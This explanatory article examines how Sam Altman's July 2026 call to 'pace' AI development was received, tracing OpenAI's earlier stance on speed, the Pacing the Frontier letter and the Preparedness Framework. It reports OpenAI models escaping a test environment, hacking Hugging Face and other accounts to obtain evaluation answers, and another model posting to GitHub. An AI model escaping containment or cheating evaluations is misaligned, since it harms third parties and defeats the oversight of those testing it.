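# How Sam Altman's July 2026 call to pace AI was received, and whether it broke with OpenAI's emphasis on speed

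## What did Altman say in July 2026, and what had just happened?

In an interview published on 28 July 2026 on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, Sam Altman told the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Pacing, as people used the word that week, means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and competes with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others for researchers, customers and computing power.

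Many reporters treated the remark as a reversal, since OpenAI had a reputation for building and releasing stronger models as fast as it could. Others saw it as carefully worded, commercially motivated, or a reaction to a bad two weeks. Which reading was right depends partly on what OpenAI did afterwards and partly on what Altman said. His exact words are less certain than the headlines suggest, because reporters paraphrased much of the interview.

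### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had contained a break-in by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and for the test had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a stronger, unreleased research prototype. Along the way they also got into accounts on four other services. In his first public statement, Altman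 wrote that OpenAI had had "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", which Fatimah (2026) quoted the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

It was OpenAI's second such disclosure in two days. On 20 July the company had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted.

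On 21 July, OpenAI drew a different lesson from the one Altman drew a week later. It announced that the primary lesson was that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". On that view, capabilities set the pace and safety work has to catch up. OpenAI did accept some slowdown, putting strict controls on its research infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while engineers patched the weaknesses. On 28 July, the day the podcast came out, it added that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed it to researchers. It wrote that it had never meant to release that model and that no model due for release was involved in the break-in.

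OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy on which dangerous capabilities require safeguards before the company develops a model further or releases it. At the highest level, "Critical", OpenAI has pledged to halt development until adequate safeguards exist. The Fortune reporter Nolan (2026), in *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development*, wrote that the outside safety experts she spoke to believed the break-in might have crossed that threshold. As of 30 July, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied that it had.

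### The interview with Patrick O'Shaughnessy

The passage that made the news, on the Hugging Face incident, takes up about three minutes of a nearly hour-long conversation on Invest Like the Best, according to the time stamps in the show notes. It comes between discussions of cheap rival models and OpenAI's mission. Altman called the break-in "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident" and the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and said he was surprised that more people did not feel it the same way. "We paused training," he said, adding that OpenAI now had to work out how to secure its test environments against models that could do this.

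Altman then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) printed the full sentence.

Each part of this is more limited than "Altman calls for a slowdown". "May have to" is a conditional: he announced no change of plan and asked nobody to slow down that day. "Harden" is a word from computer security, where to harden a system is to close its weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Read that way, the time would go to defenders, to the people who run hospitals, banks and software companies and who need to repair their systems before models of this strength become common. It is a narrower reason than a general fear of losing control of AI. And "some of these" confines the worry to certain capabilities. (Nolan's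 version of the quotation drops "some of", a small slip that makes the remark broader.)

*Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a summary by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, shifts the wording further by rendering "pace" as "slow down the rhythm" and "harden" as "adapt". Neither is a bad translation, but readers would find a plainer call to slow down than the English contains. The summary also includes the condition behind Altman's "may", which the short English quotations leave out. 龙 reports Altman as thinking that developers might have to ease off if jumps of this size became the normal rate of progress.

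Altman also raised a difficulty with his own idea. If the leading laboratories agree among themselves to slow down, they may look like a cartel. If they ask the government to impose the limit, they may look as if they are seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. 龙 and the newsletter summary in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman* both report these worries. Neither gives his English words, but the two agree closely enough that he very probably said something of the kind. A company that slowed down alone would have no reason to fear a charge of collusion, so the "we" in "we may have to pace" seems to mean the whole industry.

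"We paused training" is even vaguer. A pause is a temporary halt to some or all training or release, and in the quotation Altman named no model and gave no length of time. Accounts of the pause differ widely on how much it covered. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused "its own model training", 龙 wrote of "related" training, and Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, limited the pause to the model that had broken out.

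Park is the main but weak source for the next part of Altman's answer, on who should judge whether a model is safe. The outlet, Forkast, labels the byline a "mind", which suggests automated writing. In Park's paraphrase, Altman wanted the laboratories to create independent organisations that would evaluate one another's security and approach to safety. Park objected that such bodies would answer to nobody outside the industry and would depend on companies choosing to take part.

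Altman's remarks about power help explain his preference for this arrangement. He said much of the talk about safety was "well-founded", but some of it came from people who, perhaps half-consciously, "want to concentrate power". He was "terrified of a world where the very real fears of AI are used" to justify a rule that only "this small group of people can have it". According to The AI Corner, he opposed such a rule even if the small group promised to cure diseases in return, and he traced this feeling to growing up on an early, unsupervised internet.

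Park took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had published a proposal for mandatory safety testing on 27 July. The timing makes that doubtful, because Altman spoke of the break-in as only a few days old and so probably recorded the interview before the proposal appeared. He could still have had Amodei's general position in mind.

Altman called for pacing AI but also said he was terrified of a small group deciding for everybody else, and he did not resolve the tension between the two, at least in his reported remarks. Pacing an industry takes somebody with the authority to hold companies back, and the more effective that authority is, the closer it comes to being such a group. Evaluation bodies set up by the industry would avoid a single gatekeeper, but it is hard to see how they could restrain a laboratory that chose to ignore them.

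### Computing power and the "singularity"

Most of Altman's other remarks that week favoured speed. O'Shaughnessy's show notes for the same interview mention "the plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week". A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so each year the plan would add data centres that use as much power as about fifty reactors produce. Altman told O'Shaughnessy that demand for AI was practically unlimited if the models were good enough and cheap enough, and that OpenAI's purchases of computing power, which suppliers had once called crazy, had turned out too small. He expected the company's progress over the next twelve months to be more striking than anything in the past year. He thought artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, was very close.

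He had made the same complaint about computing power a few days earlier in an episode of another podcast, *Relentless*, released over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had "badly undershot" because he "got psyched out by the financial markets". The newsletter advised investors to expect OpenAI's spending to only rise.

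Altman also said on *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and begins to transform the world faster than people can predict. Altman describes it as a more gradual change that comes to feel routine. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the remark alongside the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. Altman still expected superintelligent AI to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

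None of this strictly contradicts the sentence about pacing. Data centres serve customers as well as training runs, and Altman argued to O'Shaughnessy that income from customers would far exceed the cost of training. A company could in principle build a gigawatt a week, run its existing models on the new machines, and hold back the next generation. But Altman forecast better models soon, and he mentioned the possible need for restraint as a complication in a plan for rapid growth.

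### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On the day the interview came out, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of designing their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories argue that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

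The experts Nolan (2026) consulted for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* explained that a laboratory that slows down alone hands the lead to less cautious rivals. The laboratories therefore want such tools to let a neutral party verify that a slowdown is really happening and hold them all to the same rules at the same time. Some of the experts compared this to nuclear arms control.

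SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total passed 1,200 the next day, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 on 2 August. Anthropic supplied the largest group. An early count that thezvi quotes found 546 signatures from its staff (about one in ten) and 350 from OpenAI's (about one in thirty).

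Even so, OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Altman had not signed when the letter appeared, though Amodei had. OpenAI did endorse the letter as a company, saying that at some point AI might be accelerating so fast that the world "will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". It said it hoped to contribute to work on the necessary tools, led by the US government and shared with other laboratories and the open-source community.

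That phrase is almost identical to the one Altman used with O'Shaughnessy. He later told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the letter, so people at the company were probably already using such language before the interview. This is some evidence that he wasn't improvising after a scare. But the reasons for pacing differ, and someone could accept one and reject the other. On the podcast, Altman wanted to give society time to protect itself against capabilities that models already had. In the letter and OpenAI's endorsement of it, the danger is that progress could accelerate once AI does the research.

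The drafters chose the word "pacing" deliberately. A pause stops training, release, or both, and a slowdown makes progress slower than it is now. Pacing means having control over the speed, which a person can want without wanting to change the speed today. thezvi praised the drafters for keeping these ideas separate, because it let people sign who thought a slowdown premature. The Decoder stressed that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. Altman had brushed off a public call for a pause in 2023, so the newer word was easier for him too.

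Some of those who signed wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming of self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another signatory, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. From outside, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was too soft. He singled out the words "may need", a hedge that also appears in Altman's sentence. Soares admitted that such wording is usually needed to get people to sign.

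### Altman in Washington

On Wednesday 29 July Altman was in Washington to show OpenAI's next family of models to senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. Reporters caught him on Capitol Hill between meetings, and he told them that he agreed with many of the principles in the letter. About his conversations with the White House he said, "We've talked about the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and he thought this was in everyone's interest. This was firmer than the podcast, where he had said "we may have to", because he now described a "need" that would grow with the models, although he still gave no date or threshold.

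Altman was also firmer about the prototype, which OpenAI had described as deactivated and he now called "permanently deactivated". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, warned that this could falsely reassure people. He argued that a model that cheats to raise its score has usually learned to do so from the way its developers trained it, and that shutting down one model leaves the training method in place. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI's models might have broken into other systems without anyone having found out yet, Altman answered, "I mean, there could be, yeah."

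Within hours, news outlets differed on what Altman wanted from the government. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he backed legislation to slow AI development. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* covered his meetings and the letter together, under a headline that turned the request for tools into a call for a slowdown. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported, more modestly, that Altman had talked with the White House about building the tools for pacing so that the government could use them later if it chose. Axios' version fits best with his on-the-record remarks that week, in which he did not mention a law to slow AI down.

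## How strongly had OpenAI favoured speed before July 2026?

In February 2023, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that slowing down might be important "to give society enough time to adapt". He gave nearly the same reason for pacing on the podcast three years later. But OpenAI also released models more and more often, and bought so much computing power that Altman admitted it looked weird for a company with its revenue. By 2025 he was asking the US Senate for regulation that would not slow the company down.

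### The 2018 Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to later agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

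If OpenAI kept its promise to leave the race, that would not necessarily slow the race down. The leading project would continue with OpenAI's help and might even finish sooner, although without OpenAI close behind, it could spend longer on safety. The promise applies only when a rival is ahead, so it does not restrain OpenAI while OpenAI leads. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to help.

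The Charter also contains an argument for speed. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An organisation that believes this can't fall far behind without giving up its purpose, so every advance by a rival is a reason to move faster. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026.

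### Why OpenAI released early

At first OpenAI was wary of releasing models. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would misuse it. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI essay from early 2025, explained why the company had changed its mind.

OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap from toy systems to world-changing ones. Nobody can learn from such a leap in advance, so OpenAI treated each model as more dangerous than it looked. Later it came to expect a long series of steadily more useful systems, with AGI as one point along the way. In that case, it can learn from each model how to make the next one safe. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, it releases a model, people use it in ways the company did not foresee, and faults appear while the model is still too weak to do great harm. OpenAI then fixes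 them in the successor. The public also has time to get used to each small improvement, and legislators have time to write rules for it, before the next one comes. OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

On this argument, releasing models often is more cautious than holding them back. If OpenAI held its models back for three years and then released the best of them, society would have to absorb three years of progress in a day, and OpenAI would have learnt nothing from public use in between. Frequent release also suits OpenAI commercially. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine its assumptions closely: that capabilities grow smoothly, that the first failures of each kind are small, and that people adapt at least as fast as OpenAI releases new models.

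On stage in April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conference, pressed Altman on how long AI failures would stay small. Altman had pointed to OpenAI's safety record, but Anderson replied that the record was beside the point when the systems' power was growing exponentially. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI’s Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025), Altman granted that the stakes were rising, but said the way to learn was to release systems and get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". That does not really answer Anderson, because feedback on weak systems shows how to repair weak systems, and somebody still has to decide when the stakes are no longer low. A few minutes later, Altman called AI agents, which act on the internet on their users' behalf, "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced".

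OpenAI partly allowed for the difficulty in its essay, writing that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it would probably test the model in "secure, controlled settings" and might release it only to trusted users.

Altman launched ChatGPT in 2022 even though, as he later recalled in an interview with Bloomberg, his own team had objected: "It's a bad decision. It's not ready" (Keegan, 2025, *Altman*).

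### What OpenAI wrote about slowing down in 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published about three months after ChatGPT, Altman defended gradual release but said OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits. He also wrote that developers might at some point need independent review before starting to train a model, and that the most advanced of them might need to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Compute, or computing power, is one of the main inputs to a stronger model, so limiting its growth is one of the more concrete ways to pace AI.

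Altman thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development could change the world surprisingly quickly, so he expected that developers would need to coordinate and slow down "at critical junctures". He added that society might need time to adapt even if developers had already solved the technical problem of making AI safe. People gave the same two reasons for pacing in July 2026. The signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter worried about runaway acceleration, and Altman asked on the podcast for time to adapt.

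Sceptics noticed how much of this lay in the future. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine a statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want, once climate change starts to be a real threat. A company can make such a promise while changing little about what it does now, and nobody can test it until the company decides the time has come.

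Altman also argued for haste because "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination". He added that reaching AGI sooner would probably slow the step from AGI to something far stronger, because there would be less of a "compute overhang". If AGI came early, fewer chips would be available to run and improve it, whereas after years of chip-building it could draw on a large stock of computing power at once. Lovely objected in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that Altman's own plans for chips worked against this. Hurrying to reach AGI before chips accumulate is hard to reconcile with helping to produce more of them.

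The overhang argument is the nearest OpenAI came to saying "faster is better", and it was a case for starting early so that the most dangerous stretch could go slowly. Commentators have used that phrase to sum up OpenAI's attitude, but it does not appear in the Charter, in OpenAI's 2023 essays on AGI and superintelligence, in Altman's written testimony to the Senate in 2025 or in the principles he published in April 2026.

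In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing models more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed it. Speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also disclosed that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4.

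That was criticism of the letter more than a defence of speed. Business Insider quoted him as saying, "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with", and he pointed out that OpenAI had spent over six months studying GPT-4 between the end of training and its release. That delay came after training, whereas the letter asked developers not to build stronger models in the first place. OpenAI had no successor in training, so for the moment it was doing roughly what the letter asked, though it had not agreed to.

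In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to regulate AI. His "number one" recommendation was a new agency to license powerful AI, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. He suggested that the agency could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Peter Wildeford later recalled this passage, and thezvi reprinted it in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

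Later that month Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about AI systems far more capable than AGI. They suggested that the leading developers could collectively agree to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" to a certain amount each year. This was pacing in the same sense as the 2026 letter, proposed three years earlier, and in principle it would have set a numerical limit. An international authority modelled on the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, would back the agreement. It could inspect any project above a certain size, require audits and restrict how widely developers released their systems.

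The three founders exempted models below a high threshold from the scheme and wanted no licences or audits for them. They also ruled out stopping altogether, writing that preventing anyone from building superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail. At the end of May, Altman signed a one-sentence public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

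### The Preparedness Framework

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its own rule for when to stop, and said it was "becoming even more careful" as its systems came closer to AGI. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, lists three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for each kind of capability.

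| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with only basic training real help in making known biological or chemical threats | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to laboratory tools |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable weaknesses | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
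| AI self-improvement | The model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have done in 2024 | The model does AI research better than any human scientist, or speeds up progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months |

OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level it needs safeguards even during development, and it has promised to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees those decisions, so nobody outside the company has to agree.

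The last entry in the table comes close to a speed limit. OpenAI gave the example of a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in four weeks. But that pace has to last for several months to meet the test, and by then OpenAI could be three or more generations further on. The other test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning.

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to build a system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI was thus aiming for something close to a capability that, under its own framework, requires a halt until safeguards are ready. The targets are compatible with that rule if the safeguards are ready in time, but OpenAI set no public date for the safeguards.

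The second version also gave OpenAI more room to move quickly. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this sentence drew criticism. The reasoning behind it is that withholding OpenAI's version of a dangerous capability protects people less once that capability is freely available elsewhere. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

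Those conditions rule out a secret or unlimited relaxation but allow a gradual one, since a developer that always stays slightly safer than the least careful company can still end up much less safe than when it began. OpenAI itself called this danger "a race to the bottom". The clause also shows that OpenAI thought its duty to be careful depended partly on what competitors do. Altman's "we may have to pace" implies the same dependence, because "we" refers to the whole industry.

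The new version also suited a quicker timetable. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models "more often than ever", sometimes without much new training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional, slower expert studies. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse if automated tests do the same work, but they weaken Altman's defence at MIT, where he offered the long wait before GPT-4's release as proof that OpenAI was careful.

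### The Senate, the race and the "code red"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, recorded the exchange and noted a marked shift from the hearing two years before.

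Cruz called the process "heavy-handed" in his question, and few witnesses would defend a process with that label. GigaLaw's headline applied Altman's answer to AI regulation in general, although he said at the same hearing that self-regulation was not enough and that he favoured rules based on risk. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) more accurately limited his objection to prior approval by the government.

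Even on that narrower reading he had changed his position, because a licence is a form of prior approval. Altman could have reconciled the two positions by saying that only systems far beyond today's should need a licence, as *Governance of superintelligence* had implied in 2023. In 2025 he gave a different explanation: "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" that policy could go too far. Senator Maria Cantwell asked him and three other witnesses whether the government's standards institute needed to set standards for AI. The other three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and told Cruz that the industry needed "the space to innovate and to move quickly".

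He told the committee that America shapes the world through products that people everywhere want to use, and that if rules hold American models back, people will use somebody else's. He gave the example of Europe, where OpenAI's new features often arrived late because of what he described as a long approval process. On this argument, delay harms the country without giving society more time to adapt, a benefit that had been central to what he wrote in 2023.

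*Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), his written statement for the same hearing, explained why OpenAI kept spending. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so spending must multiply to keep progress steady. If one step of improvement takes ten times the resources, the next step of the same size takes a hundred times the original amount. He argued that the spending was worthwhile because the value of each further step to society grows even faster. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," he wrote, and cited Stargate, a planned $500 billion investment in American AI infrastructure.

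By that October, OpenAI was announcing deals so quickly that the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* joked that reading out the past month's announcements might use up their half hour. The machines also serve customers, but OpenAI can pay for them only by growing, which makes any later slowdown more expensive.

Altman gave perhaps his plainest answer about slowing down in July 2025, when the comedian Theo Von asked him on a podcast whether there should be some "slowing things down". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, reported that Altman compared the situation to a "race" and said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, somebody else would, perhaps somebody who cared less about the consequences. Apart from the word "race", this is Lichtenberg's paraphrase, so the details may not be exact. Still, the answer is close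 to the Charter's argument that OpenAI has to stay in front to do any good. Altman treated the race as a reason to keep going, whereas a year later the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter responded to the same problem by calling for the means to slow down together.

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released its strong Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, added that the memo promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, would arrive the following week.

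The memo shows that a competitor's release changed what OpenAI worked on within a fortnight. Altman put off some projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, to free people for ChatGPT. Nothing in these reports shows that OpenAI skipped safety work to meet the date. Goldman judged that the company "cannot afford to slow down", because it was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed growing revenue to satisfy its investors.

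### The April 2026 principles and the July remark

On 26 April 2026, three months before the podcast, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's strategy in *Our principles*, with more stress on how long adaptation takes. He wrote that society has to understand and integrate each new level of capability, and that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". He also wrote that as models became better at hacking, people would need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. So when he said in July that society needed to "harden", he was drawing on an idea he had already published.

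In the same statement he defended "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", because he believed that cheap and plentiful AI would make everyone richer. He called OpenAI's old worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". The new principles contain no equivalent of the Charter's promise to assist a rival. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and noted that the older one explicitly mentions building AGI safely and beneficially, while the newer one also calls for society to contend with each level of capability. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI had separately dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. Neither change is strong evidence about pace, and the April principles still commit OpenAI to making safe systems. A month later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that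 the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

In the podcast remark, Altman still wanted to give society time to prepare, which is the purpose of iterative deployment, but he was no longer confident that steady releases would provide enough of it. Releasing models in small steps prepares people only for the models OpenAI releases. The prototype in the Hugging Face break-in had never been released, and it escaped from the kind of closed setting where OpenAI had planned to study models too risky to deploy.

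Releasing models less often would not solve this. If OpenAI kept training at full speed, each release would be a bigger jump, which iterative deployment is supposed to prevent, and the strongest models would spend longer in the test environments that had just failed. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's argument and also thinks society is falling behind has to support slowing development as well as release. Altman's sentence was about "the rate of AI development", so it follows naturally from the company's earlier reasoning once people stop adapting as fast as the models improve. In 2023 and again in April 2026, he had placed that moment in the future. In July he connected it with something that had already happened, although he still said "may".

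## How did TechCrunch and other news outlets describe the remarks?

On the day the interview came out, the technology news site TechCrunch ran its story under the headline "Sam Altman is ready to decelerate". The headline left out the "may" and the "we" in Altman's statement that "we may have to pace". The news aggregator Ground News grouped eleven articles under the same headline, including one whose own headline said only that a slowdown "may be needed".

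TechCrunch came back to the subject twice in the next five days, with a good deal more doubt.

### The *Equity* discussion

At the end of July, Kirsten Korosec, Anthony Ha and Sean O'Kane discussed the remark on *Equity*, TechCrunch's podcast. TechCrunch introduced the episode by saying that after "years of pushing full speed ahead on AI", Altman "says maybe it's time" for the industry to pace itself. This presents the remark as a reversal, though the "maybe" makes it a tentative one. The introduction also promised a discussion of whether the industry was ready to slow down "or just spooked". If the laboratories were just spooked by the break-in, their caution would presumably fade as they forgot it.

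On 2 August Ha published a write-up of the discussion, "Sam Altman and AI's decel debate". "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", a usually unfriendly label that enthusiasts for fast AI progress give to people who want to slow it down. O'Kane called the remark a possible inflection point, but stressed that Altman had not asked for a pause. He expected the laboratories to drop their caution once their incentives favoured speed again.

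The hosts discussed incentives several times in the episode, according to Recall's *Sam Altman isn't the only one who wants to pump the brakes* (2026), an automated summary that does not identify which host made which point. They asked how OpenAI could pace its technology while it needed revenue and growth, and briefly discussed how a stock-market listing affects what a company can say about safety. They also worried that Elon Musk, who had been cautious about AI when he helped found OpenAI but now argued for acceleration, could undo any restraint the other companies had agreed on if his AI products became popular.

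Ha rejected the choice between acceleration and deceleration. In Recall's account, the alternative was to build better guardrails and look for other paths. As examples, the hosts discussed a call by Hugging Face's chief executive for companies such as OpenAI to publish much more after an incident, and a proposal that a company whose models can help with cyberattacks should spend as much on defences against them. They also asked who pays when an AI system does harm, and whether the companies answer to their shareholders or to the public. All of this can go ahead at any speed of development. Anyone who shares Ha's view will find it rather narrow to ask whether Altman has reversed his position, since that question is only about speed and not about what a company does to make its models safe.

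The hosts blamed poor security for the break-in as much as they blamed the model. According to Recall's summary, they said OpenAI had failed to secure a test site that should have had no internet access. They also said security researchers had found the model's attack "loud and messy" rather than stealthy, so OpenAI should have been able to prevent it easily. This weakens the link Altman drew between the break-in and pacing. If careless security was the cause, OpenAI could fix its test environments and keep training at the same speed.

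Reporting by Fortune's Nolan only partly supports the hosts. She wrote that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, which is harder to guard against than an opening left by mistake. OpenAI's barriers may therefore have been better than the hosts implied, but its monitoring still looks poor, since Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The hosts also granted that human error becomes riskier as models become more powerful. Because people will keep making mistakes, this is still a reason to pace development, though a less dramatic one than a machine going rogue.

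### How "may have to pace" became "slow down"

Many journalists replaced "pace" with "slow" in Altman's sentence, and some dropped "may have to". The first change is mostly fair to Altman. Pacing doesn't always mean slowing down, but he wanted it "to give ourselves enough time", which requires going slower. Dropping "may have to" distorts his meaning more, because it turns a possibility into a wish or a plan.

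The news agency AFP presented a slowdown as a possibility, reporting Altman's argument that developers "might need to voluntarily pump the brakes". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran the report as *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. AFP also quoted, in English, a concern that other summaries had only paraphrased. Altman wanted any such step taken "in a way that does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone" or like "collusion among the frontier labs". "That's going to take some work," he added. AFP's readers would have learnt that he saw a difficult problem to solve before anybody slowed down.

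The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, ran nearly the same text as AFP under the headline *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare*. The headline changed "may be needed" to "call for", though the article still said "might need to".

*Sam Altman évoque un ralentissement volontaire du développement de l'IA* (2026), from the French-language Vietnamese newspaper Lecourrier.vn, conveyed the remark rather well. The verb "évoque" means to mention something or raise it as an idea. The newspaper wrote that developers might have to slow down so that the whole "écosystème informatique" (the world of computing) could prepare. This wording is narrower than Altman's "society", but closer to the security sense of "harden" than AFP's English, in which society gets "a chance to catch up".

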